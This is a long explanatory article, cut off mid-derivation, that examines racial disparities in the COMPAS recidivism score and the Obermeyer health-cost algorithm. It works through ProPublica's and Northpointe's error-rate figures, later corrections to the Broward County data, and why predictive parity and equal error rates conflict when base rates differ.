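# Unintended discrimination by predictive decision systems: the COMPAS recidivism score and the Obermeyer health-algorithm study

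## What are the two systems, and how can a prediction discriminate without using race?

A risk score is a number that ranks people by the predicted chance or size of a future outcome. American institutions use these scores widely. Lenders use them to decide who gets credit, courts to decide who waits for trial at home, and hospitals to decide which patients get extra nursing. A score can leave one racial group worse off than another even if nobody intended it and the software never receives anyone's race. Two American cases have shaped how people think about this problem.

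The first system, COMPAS, is a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white defendants. The second system is a commercial score that health systems use to pick patients for additional care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that this score underrated the needs of Black patients because it predicted their medical costs instead of their illness.

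A high COMPAS score may lead to a higher bond or closer supervision for a defendant, while a high health score gets a patient help. The main worry is therefore a score that is too high for the defendant or too low for the patient.

### Building a risk score

Suppose a county wants to predict which of the people it arrests this year will be arrested again. It starts with files on, say, 10,000 people it released five years ago. Each file lists facts that officials knew on the day of release, such as age, earlier arrests and employment, which are called input features. The file also records whether police arrested the person again within two years. This outcome is the label, which the developer trains a model to predict. A statistical procedure then searches for a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum best separates the people who were arrested again from those who were not. The finished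 formula might add points for each earlier arrest and subtract points for each year of age. When an official enters a new person's details, the formula returns a number.

Before the score can affect a decision, someone has to pick a threshold above which the county treats a person as high risk, and decide what happens to people who score above it. The consequence could be automatic detention, a closer look by a judge, or a line in a report that the judge is free to ignore. In many states, judges see such a score when they sentence. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) lists the typical inputs as age, employment history and prior criminal record.

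Developers make many choices before anyone sees a score. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argues that the choices behind recidivism (return to crime) tools involve value judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, and that developers make them without any law to guide them. The choice of label, the outcome a system is trained to predict, probably matters most. Court files record arrests rather than crime, and hospital files record bills rather than illness, so the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the user cares about.

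### COMPAS

Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded the company Northpointe in 1989. Its core product, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), dates from 1998. They sold the company to the Canadian conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011, and it has traded as equivant since 2017.

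COMPAS starts from a 137-item questionnaire. Staff take some answers from criminal records, and the defendant supplies the rest. One item reads "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?" In another, the defendant agrees or disagrees with the statement "A hungry person has a right to steal." None of the items is about race.

Most of these answers do not affect the recidivism scores. They contribute to "needs" scales, on topics such as housing and social isolation, which help a probation officer plan treatment. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists 25 items used in the general recidivism score and 28 in the violent recidivism score. A 2018 journal article said the risk score used all 137 answers. In reply, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said it used six inputs, apparently counting each group of related answers as one.

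The company has published the inputs to the violent score: current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering history of violence, history of noncompliance (such as an offence committed while on probation) and problems with work or schooling. According to a table in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), compiled from the documentation, the general score uses subscales on criminal involvement and substance abuse instead of those on violence and noncompliance. The guide's own description differs slightly and also mentions criminal associates and early delinquency.

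For the violent score the guide prints a formula. With a separate weight *w* for each input, it amounts to this:

violent risk score = − *w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × work and school problems + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

Each weight reflects how strongly that input was correlated with new violent offences in Northpointe's study data. The values are a trade secret. The shape of the formula is also in some doubt, since Rudin and colleagues found that scores in Florida do not fall in a straight line with age, as the version printed in the company's guide implies they should. The company replied that the guide gave only an "informal" description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) responded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the description is an equation.

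Age strongly affects the violent risk score, whatever the exact relationship. The guide describes an imaginary man of 51 with five earlier arrests for violent or weapons offences, the first at 33. He ranks in the top tenth for history of violence, but his violent risk score is only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, his score would be 8. The current charge does not affect the violent score, because Northpointe found that it did not help predict later violence.

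The score that a judge or officer sees is a rank. Northpointe took a norm group of people already in the criminal justice system, sorted them by raw score and divided the list into ten equal parts, called deciles. A new defendant's decile shows where he would fall in that list. In the guide's composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87. A raw score of −0.40 or less puts someone in the low band (deciles 1 to 4), a score above that and up to 0.20 in the medium band (5 to 7), and anything higher in the high band (8 to 10). COMPAS therefore has two natural thresholds, and anyone who studies its errors must first decide whether "medium" counts as a flag.

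Deciles are relative, so a person's decile depends on the norm group, which each agency chooses. The guide warns that a low decile relative to unusually violent offenders may not mean a low risk of violence. It offers eight norm groups, split by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or all combined), and the default is to compare men with men and women with women. Sex therefore explicitly affects the score, but none of the norm groups depends on race.

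The general score was built to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Its deciles are not probabilities, so a 10 does not mean that a new offence is certain. Among people on probation in New York, police rearrested about 64 percent of those in the top decile and 9 percent of those in the bottom one.

Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections staff. Brennan told a Wisconsin court that he had "wanted to stay away from the courts" and had softened only gradually. ProPublica reported that by 2016, officials in Fort Lauderdale used the scores when setting bond amounts, most of New York State's probation departments had adopted them, and Wisconsin used them at each step from sentencing to parole. COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) describes a New Mexico jail where staff run it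 within 72 hours of admission to set a person's custody level. The outcome of interest there is misconduct inside the jail rather than a new arrest after release.

The score is not supposed to be final in any of these places. Staff at the New Mexico jail can override it on 14 approved grounds, and according to the guide, staff can be expected to disagree with it in about a tenth of cases.

### The health score

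Some patients have several chronic illnesses, see many doctors and end up in hospital when nobody coordinates their treatment. Health systems offer them care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses, reserved appointment slots and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so a health system cannot enrol everyone and wants to enrol those who would gain most.

Working out which patients would gain most from the programme is hard, because it means comparing how each would fare with it and without it. Health systems simplify the task by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. They then only have to predict need, which a risk score can do.

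Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. They did not name its maker. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like it to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The score's inputs are age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all taken from one year of insurance claims. Its developers excluded race. The label it is trained to predict is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

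There are reasons to predict spending even when the aim is to find sick people. Sicker patients generally cost more, insurers already hold precise cost data, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Health also has no single agreed measure. Predicting cost was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

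The hospital used two score thresholds to select patients for the programme. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background from the medical record to their primary care doctor and prompted the doctor to consider the programme. Enrolment then depended on the doctor's response and on administrative rules, such as which practice the patient attended. Places were scarce, with only 1.3 percent of the yearly patient records in the study ending in enrolment. A patient with a low score might never be referred to the doctor for consideration.

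### Measuring the errors

Arguments about both systems use a few statistics that are easy to mix up. The table below uses invented numbers for two groups of 100 people and a score with only two values, flagged and not flagged. "Outcome" can stand for a new arrest or anything else a label records.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, had the outcome | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, did not have it | 20 | 10 |
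| Not flagged, had the outcome | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, did not have it | 40 | 60 |
| Base rate | 40/100 = 40% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 30/50 = 60% | 15/25 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 10/70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 15/30 = 50% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, regardless of score. In group A, it is 40% (30 + 10 people out of 100).

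Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had the outcome. A judge deciding how seriously to take a defendant's flag would want this figure. It is 60 percent in both groups, and having equal values at a given threshold is called predictive parity.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flagged anyway. Group A has 60 such people, of whom the score flagged 20, and group B has 70, of whom it flagged 10. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about this rate, which is more than twice as high in group A in the table. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the score did not flag, which is 10 out of 40 in group A and 15 out of 30 in group B. Error rate balance requires both rates to be equal across the groups, and here neither is.

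Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. It resembles predictive parity but applies at every score, including the low ones. The invented score is calibrated because, in both groups, 60 percent of flagged people and 20 percent of unflagged people have the outcome (the unflagged figures are 10 of 50 in group A and 15 of 75 in group B). It also satisfies predictive parity, yet its mistakes fall very differently on the two groups, a combination that was the central issue in the dispute over COMPAS.

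The last measure, AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold and describes how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Group A has 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The person with the outcome has the higher score in 30 × 40 = 1,200 of them, and 1,000 are ties, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.68 for group B. Random ordering would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes an AUC from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong, though a score in that range still misorders many pairs.

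### How a score without race can treat groups differently

A formula that leaves out race can still include items that correlate with it. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that "accuracy goes down" without them. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants how hard it is for them, compared with others, to get a job above minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues call this item a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

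A feature correlated with race may carry real information about individuals, as employment does if people without work are more likely to be arrested again whatever their race. But it may also act as a stand-in for race itself. Suppose that 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B will be arrested again, and that where a person lives makes no difference to this. Group A makes up 80 percent of the north side of town and 20 percent of the south side. A model that uses postcodes but not race will predict a risk of 38 percent for northerners and 32 percent for southerners, because postcode partly indicates race. A member of group B who lives in the north therefore has a predicted risk of 38 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent.

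Differences can also appear when every feature is informative and the label is accurate. If two groups have different base rates, a score that predicts well will tend to be higher for the group with the higher rate, and a single threshold will then flag more of its members. In the invented table, the base rates are 40 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, but the score flags twice as many people in group A, 50 compared with 25. Whether that is unfair is open to argument, and the answer may depend on why the base rates differ.

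The label can also be the problem. Two people with equally severe diabetes may receive different amounts of care. One lives beside a clinic and sees a specialist every month. The other misses appointments because they have no car and their employer will not give them time off. A year later, the insurer's records show a large bill for the first patient and a small one for the second, and a model trained on bills will rate people like the second patient as needing less care. Arrests can mislead in a similar way if police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another where people break the law just as often. This kind of error is called label bias, and it arises when the label differs systematically from the outcome of interest, often by group.

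Label bias is hard to detect from the data alone because every rate in the table compares the score with the recorded outcome. If the records are skewed, a score can be calibrated and have balanced error rates but still mispredict the outcome its user cares about.

None of these routes requires a prejudiced programmer, so they can produce disparate impact without intentional discrimination. Intentional discrimination means treating people worse because of their race. Criminologists who forecast crime often used race as a predictor until about the 1970s, according to a survey by the law professor Bernard Harcourt that ProPublica cites. A developer who picked postcodes to shut out a racial group would also be discriminating intentionally, even with no column for race in the data. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether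 or not anyone intended it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of people whom officials scored soon after arrest, looks for disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

A rule can have a disparate impact without being wrong. A hospital that offers more nursing to older patients will serve some racial groups more than others because their members are older on average, and few people would object. The harder questions are whether the rule serves a legitimate purpose and whether another rule would serve it with less harm. How far American law requires anyone to answer these questions is contested. Answering them also takes data on race, which the score leaves out. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race.

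## What did ProPublica find, and does the analysis hold up?

ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS had a higher false alarm rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among defendants in one Florida county who had no new arrest over two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. Those two figures have held up, but some others in the article have not, and neither have some that its critics used against it.

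### How the reporters built their data

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's reporters chose the county for its size and the state's strong open-records laws, according to their methods paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They requested records from the sheriff's office and received scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They excluded assessments made at probation, parole and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage.

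ProPublica's reporters checked the scores against what happened to each person afterwards. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, running up to 1 April 2016, and added jail and state prison records. They matched people across the files by first name, last name and date of birth. Some records contained wrong names or birth dates, which produced false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found errors in 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

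The reporters counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years and booked into jail for a criminal offence committed after the one that led to the COMPAS assessment. They excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for older crimes. For the violent score, they counted only the violent crimes on the FBI's list: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

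The reporters also tried to remove people for whom they had less than two years of information, but they made an error that no one reported until 2019. The resulting dataset had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

### The error rates

For the main analysis, anyone in the medium or high band (decile 5 and above) counted as flagged. The counts and the rates that follow from them are these:

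| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

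False alarms were more common for Black defendants, while low scores for people whom police did arrest again were much more common for white defendants. But among flagged defendants, police rearrested a similar share of both groups, with a slightly higher share for Black defendants.

The reporters took their method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services. Whiteacre had examined a rival score, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, among 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that the score wrongly classed 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men and 25 percent of Hispanic men.

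When the reporters counted only the high band as flagged, the false positive rate dropped to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about two to about three.

The violent score shows a similar pattern. Its false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 percent, respectively. ProPublica called the score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent crime. This is a little unfair. Violent arrests were rare in the sample, and only about 8 percent of the people who were not flagged had one, so the flag did separate people to some extent. ProPublica also described the general score as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" because 61 percent of flagged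 people had a new arrest. This comparison has a similar flaw. About 45 percent of the whole sample had a new arrest, so people flagged by a coin flip would have had about the same rate.

### "45 percent more likely"

ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after controlling for criminal history, later arrests, age and sex. For the score for risk of violent crime, the figure was 77 percent.

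These numbers come from a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. Researchers who test a risk score normally use it to predict new arrests. The reporters instead used the score itself (medium or high, as opposed to low) as the outcome, and one of their explanatory factors was whether the person had a new arrest in the next two years. Nobody could have known that on the day of the assessment, but the reporters included it to compare Black and white defendants who were alike in whether they were arrested again.

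The fitted equation, leaving out the smaller racial groups, was:

log odds of a higher score = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 0.269 × number of prior offences + 0.686 (if a new arrest followed) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.221 (if female) − 0.311 (if the charge was a misdemeanour)

The coefficient for Black defendants, 0.477, corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.477, or 1.61. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio of 1.61 doesn't mean "61 percent more likely". Converting it to a ratio of probabilities requires a baseline. The baseline for the 45 percent figure is a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not arrested again afterwards. His log odds are −1.526, a probability of 17.9 percent. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the log odds are −1.049 and the probability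 is 25.9 percent, which is 1.45 times as high.

The ratio is different for other defendants. Under the same equation, a man under 25 with two prior offences who is later arrested again has a 73 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and an 82 percent chance if he is Black, which makes him about 11 percent more likely to get one if he is Black. The article's statement that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score is therefore true of the baseline defendant but overstates the difference for many others.

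Northpointe objected that the models were misspecified and the risk ratios miscalculated. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that they were testing whether race was related to the score after adjusting for other factors, not trying to predict who would reoffend. That is a reasonable question, and there is nothing wrong in principle with a regression that has the score as its outcome.

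COMPAS does not receive race, so the race coefficient must reflect inputs that differ between the groups on average and that the regression omits or measures crudely. The reporters did not control for drug problems, work or schooling, and they sorted age into only three bands. One cannot tell from the coefficient whether such inputs are unfair stand-ins for race.

Controlling for new arrests settles less than it seems to, because whether someone is arrested within two years is partly luck. People with no new arrest include some whose risk was 60 percent and some whose risk was 10 percent. If one group contains more high-risk people, its members who avoid arrest will still have higher scores on average, even if every score matches the person's actual risk. The regression therefore adds less evidence beyond the false positive rates than the article implied.

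### Northpointe's defence

The company published a 37-page critique in July 2016. It argued, according to the summary in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, that the reporters used statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, and that the evidence of bias disappears when the right statistics are used.

Northpointe argued that error rates should be calculated among the people the score flagged. Of the 2,174 Black defendants it flagged, 805 (37 percent) had no new arrest, compared with 349 of the 854 white defendants it flagged (41 percent). By this measure, the score was wrong slightly more often about white defendants. Northpointe also reported an AUC of 0.69 for both groups, which means the score ranked people about equally well within each group.

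ProPublica and Northpointe used the same counts. Both started with the 805 Black defendants who were flagged but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by all the Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45 percent, and Northpointe divided it by all the Black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37 percent.

The article did not make this easy to see. Its table of errors had a row called "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 44.9 percent for African Americans. Many readers would take that to mean that 44.9 percent of African Americans labelled higher risk did not reoffend, and Northpointe complained that ProPublica had presented one kind of error as if it were the other. ProPublica rejected the complaint in its technical response. But in a companion reply for general readers, it made the same mistake, writing that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants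 were misclassified". The correct figure for that group is 37 percent.

The reporters addressed base rates with the logistic regression and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the share of future arrestees who were flagged, divided by the share of other defendants who were flagged. It shows how much a flag should raise the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. (The odds ratio in the regression is also 1.61, by coincidence.) ProPublica concluded that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants.

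That conclusion is wrong. Without the score, the odds of a new arrest are 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, for a Black defendant and 966 to 1,488, or 0.65, for a white defendant. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, raising them to 1.70 and 1.45. A flagged Black defendant is therefore still more likely to be arrested again than a flagged white defendant. ProPublica's table likewise gives rearrest rates of 63 percent for flagged Black defendants and 59 percent for flagged white defendants. The higher likelihood ratio for white defendants means that a flag adds more information about them, since their risk was lower to begin with.

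ProPublica had a better case on the threshold. Northpointe said that merging the medium and high bands inflated the false positive rate. The reporters replied, correctly, that the company's guide says both bands "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low scores do, and that the racial disparity was larger when only the high band was used.

Northpointe also found an error in one of the data files, where time periods that should have been consecutive overlapped. ProPublica conceded the error but said that it affected four of 10,985 people and changed nothing. Its reporters in turn accused Northpointe of making the two groups look more alike than they were by smoothing the curves that plot the score's hits against its false alarms. The unsmoothed curves do differ a little, but the areas under them are so close that the difference matters less than either side's tone suggests.

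The reporters best defended their story in the companion reply. They argued that judges and other users may find the score equally useful for both groups, but a defendant who has wrongly received a high score will see it differently. They quoted the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be correctly calibrated and still be "unfair to different groups".

The reporters never defined bias. In August 2016 the data scientist Abe Gong, posting as abegong (2016) on the code-sharing site GitHub, pressed Jeff Larson of ProPublica to say whether he was claiming that COMPAS overestimated Black defendants' risk on average, or that it was unfair even though it did not. Larson had argued that officials act on thresholds, so the errors that matter in practice are those at the threshold. He answered Gong's question only by telling him to look more closely at the published articles.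 Gong thought the two sides were talking past each other, which seems right. A proof that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides came soon afterwards.

### Tests for predictive bias

In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a much angrier rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They used the reporters' data on the 5,278 Black and white defendants with complete records and applied a definition of bias from educational testing. Under that definition, a test is unbiased if the fitted line relating score to rearrest has the same slope and intercept for each group, which in effect means the test is calibrated.

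They found no significant difference in either. Once their model contained a person's age, sex and COMPAS decile, adding race barely helped it to predict a new arrest (the odds ratio was 1.09, not distinguishable from 1). The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. The share of people with a new arrest rose with each band in much the same way:

| COMPAS band | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
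| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

This is good evidence that a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Where the figures differ, Black defendants had slightly more new arrests than white defendants in the same score band. We would expect them to have had fewer if COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk of arrest.

The test can detect bias, because it found some by sex. In the same regression, women had much lower odds of a new arrest than men with the same decile score (an odds ratio of 0.61). ProPublica had also noticed this difference. About 48 percent of women rated high-risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61 percent of men rated high-risk. Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

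Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's method on several points. ProPublica had already answered some of the same points when Northpointe raised them, and it replied to the paper by publishing an annotated copy.

The critics said that ProPublica had used the wrong sample, since Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, and that this alone discredited the study. ProPublica answered that Broward County used the score mainly before trial. That answer seems sufficient, because the score's errors matter to the people the county uses it on, even if it was designed for others. The score also still predicted about as well in this new setting, since the AUC that the critics calculated on this sample is about as high as the 0.68 that Northpointe reported in its own validation study.

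They said the reporters had forced a three-band score into two categories. They recommended running the analysis twice, grouping the medium band first with high and then with low, and did so. When medium and high scores both counted as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates in their sample were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When only high scores counted, the rates were 14 and 5 percent. They described this as "a somewhat different pattern of results". The rates do differ, but the racial gap appears both times, so these tables replicate ProPublica's main finding.

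Their complaint about statistical significance is stronger. The reporters fitted a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different groups are arrested again. High-risk white defendants were rearrested at 3.61 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The p-value for this difference was 0.0574, and for the matching comparison of medium with low risk it was 0.0578. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. ProPublica called the result "almost statistically significant" and concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues replied that even trivial differences can pass the usual test in a sample of over 10,000 defendants, so the threshold should have been far stricter, perhaps 0.001.

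They are right that the reporters claimed too much. ProPublica defended the comparison by saying that if the gap between high and low scorers differs by race, then a high score means something different for a Black defendant. Even taking the estimates at face value, that is misleading. The ratio between high and low scorers is smaller for Black defendants mostly because low-band Black defendants were arrested about 32 percent more often than low-band white defendants, according to the model's coefficients. In the high band, the rate for Black defendants was still about 9 percent higher than for white defendants. For the violent score, the reporters found no significant difference of this kind.

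The critics were open about their policy motive. They feared that ProPublica's article would scare policymakers away from risk scores when both American parties were interested in reducing imprisonment. They did not endorse COMPAS or the use of any risk score in sentencing. They also acknowledged that they measured recidivism only by new arrests and that their paper had not gone through blind peer review.

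### A mistake that both sides missed

ProPublica published its data, so hundreds of researchers could have checked how the reporters built the two-year file, but most of those who used it did not. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the people in the file by COMPAS assessment date and found a problem with the data.

The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should not have been in the file. The reporters removed these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, so the file wrongly included 998 recidivists.

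Removing them cuts the sample from 7,214 to 6,216 and the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent. The effects on the main comparison are uneven:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 969 | 505 | 330 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 375 | 461 | 314 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
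| Share flagged | 59% | 57% | 35% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates could have changed but hardly did, because the 998 extra recidivists had much the same scores as the others (COMPAS had flagged 62 percent of them, compared with 63 percent of the rest). The AUC barely changes for the same reason.

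The predictive values fall considerably. The article reported that 61 percent of flagged people had a new arrest, but the correct figure is 52 percent. Northpointe used the same file without noticing the problem, so its figures are also wrong. The share of flagged people with no new arrest was 45 percent for Black defendants and 51 percent for white defendants, not 37 and 41 percent. Northpointe's argument still holds, because the score was wrong less often about flagged Black defendants than about flagged white defendants, by a slightly wider margin than it had reported. The arrest rates that Flores and colleagues reported for each band are also too high.

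One of ProPublica's arguments fails once the data are corrected. In its reply for general readers, ProPublica said that COMPAS put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk group (59 percent, when 51 percent had a new arrest) and too few white defendants (35 percent, when 39 percent did). In the corrected data, COMPAS flagged 32 percent of white defendants and 30 percent had a new arrest, so it no longer appears to have flagged too few. The argument was weak anyway, because the share of people flagged depends on the chosen threshold. If only the high band is counted, COMPAS flagged far fewer people in both groups than police later arrested.

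Barenstein did not rerun the regression behind the "45 percent more likely" figure. The regression's sample has the same fault, with a recidivism rate of 45.5 percent. Correcting this probably would not change the coefficient for race much, since the regression already compares people with the same arrest outcome, but the exact figure is uncertain. The reporters also calculated age as of April 2016, which makes everyone look older than they were when they were scored. This error matters because age was one of the most powerful factors in the model.

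Barenstein listed other oddities without trying to fix them. The reporters had dropped the last 756 people in the original file for no apparent reason, and could find no usable case information for 719. Another 688 people had more than one assessment date. Anyone who moved to another state and was arrested there may have been recorded as having no new arrest. A more awkward problem is that judges saw the scores. If a high score led to a longer stay in jail before trial, and the stay changed the person's chance of a later arrest, then the score had altered the outcome it was supposed to predict.

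### Hispanic defendants

Nearly all of this argument was about Black and white defendants. In *The Biased Algorithm*, the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else and reported a different kind of failure.

Hispanic defendants had lower scores on average and fewer new arrests, but the score was worse at distinguishing those who would be arrested again from those who wouldn't. Its AUC was significantly lower for them on both scales, and their arrest rate hardly rose between the medium and high bands. In the high band, 57 percent of Hispanic defendants had a new arrest, compared with 75 percent of others. Hamilton also applied the test that had shown no bias between Black and white defendants. For Hispanic defendants, it showed a flatter slope on the general scale (p = 0.015) and a lower intercept on the violent one (p = 0.04), which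 means the violent score overpredicted for them. In the medium band for violence, 8 percent of Hispanic defendants had a violent arrest, compared with 27 percent of others. The rate for Hispanic defendants was lower in this band than in the low band.

Some of this is probably noise. Only 894 of the 6,172 people in the general sample were neither Black nor white, and not all of those were Hispanic. On the violent scale, the Hispanic arrest rate fell to zero at decile 7, rose at 8 and 9, and fell back to zero at 10, which suggests very small numbers more than anything about Hispanic defendants. Hamilton thought cultural differences were the likely cause but did not test this. The data also contain the cutoff mistake, so the arrest rates are too high for everybody. Barenstein pointed out that the violent file ProPublica released also wrongly leaves out people whose only new arrests were for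 non-violent offences.

The errors are also less one-sided than the title of Hamilton's article suggests. COMPAS missed most of the Hispanic defendants who were later arrested again. It put 14 percent of them in the high band. In ProPublica's regression, a Hispanic defendant's odds of a higher score were about a third lower than those of a comparable white defendant. Many Hispanic defendants therefore got a lower score than their later record would justify, which did them no harm. Those in the high band do have grounds for complaint, because a judge would take them to be as risky as anyone else in it. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by saying that a high score is equally reliable whoever receives it, but that appears not to hold for these defendants.

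## Why can a score be equally predictive for two groups and still err unequally?

In Broward County, a COMPAS flag was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants. These findings are mathematically linked because, when two groups have different base rates, a score whose flags are equally reliable for both will almost always have different error rates. Two papers proved versions of this within a year of ProPublica's article. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between such measures to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

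### An identity for any yes-or-no flag

The simplest version comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It needs only the two-by-two table that sorts people by whether the score flagged them and whether they had the outcome. Let p be a group's base rate, and write PPV, FPR and FNR for its positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate. If the group has N people:

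1. pN people have the outcome, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags are correct and a share 1 − PPV are false alarms, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. The number of false alarms is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome. Dividing the false alarms by this number gives the false positive rate.

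The N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first term, p/(1 − p), is the odds of the outcome in the group. The equation holds for any group and any way of flagging people, because it only rearranges four counts. The published Broward counts, with medium and high scores as flags, give:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
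| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product (FPR) | 45% | 23% |

Suppose a developer built a new score for the same county, with a positive predictive value of 61 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both groups. The last two terms would then be the same for both groups, and their product would be 0.39/0.61 × 0.65, or 0.416. The false positive rate would have to be 0.416 × 1.059 = 44 percent for Black defendants and 0.416 × 0.649 = 27 percent for white defendants. The developer could close this gap only by changing the positive predictive value or the false negative rate for at least one group.

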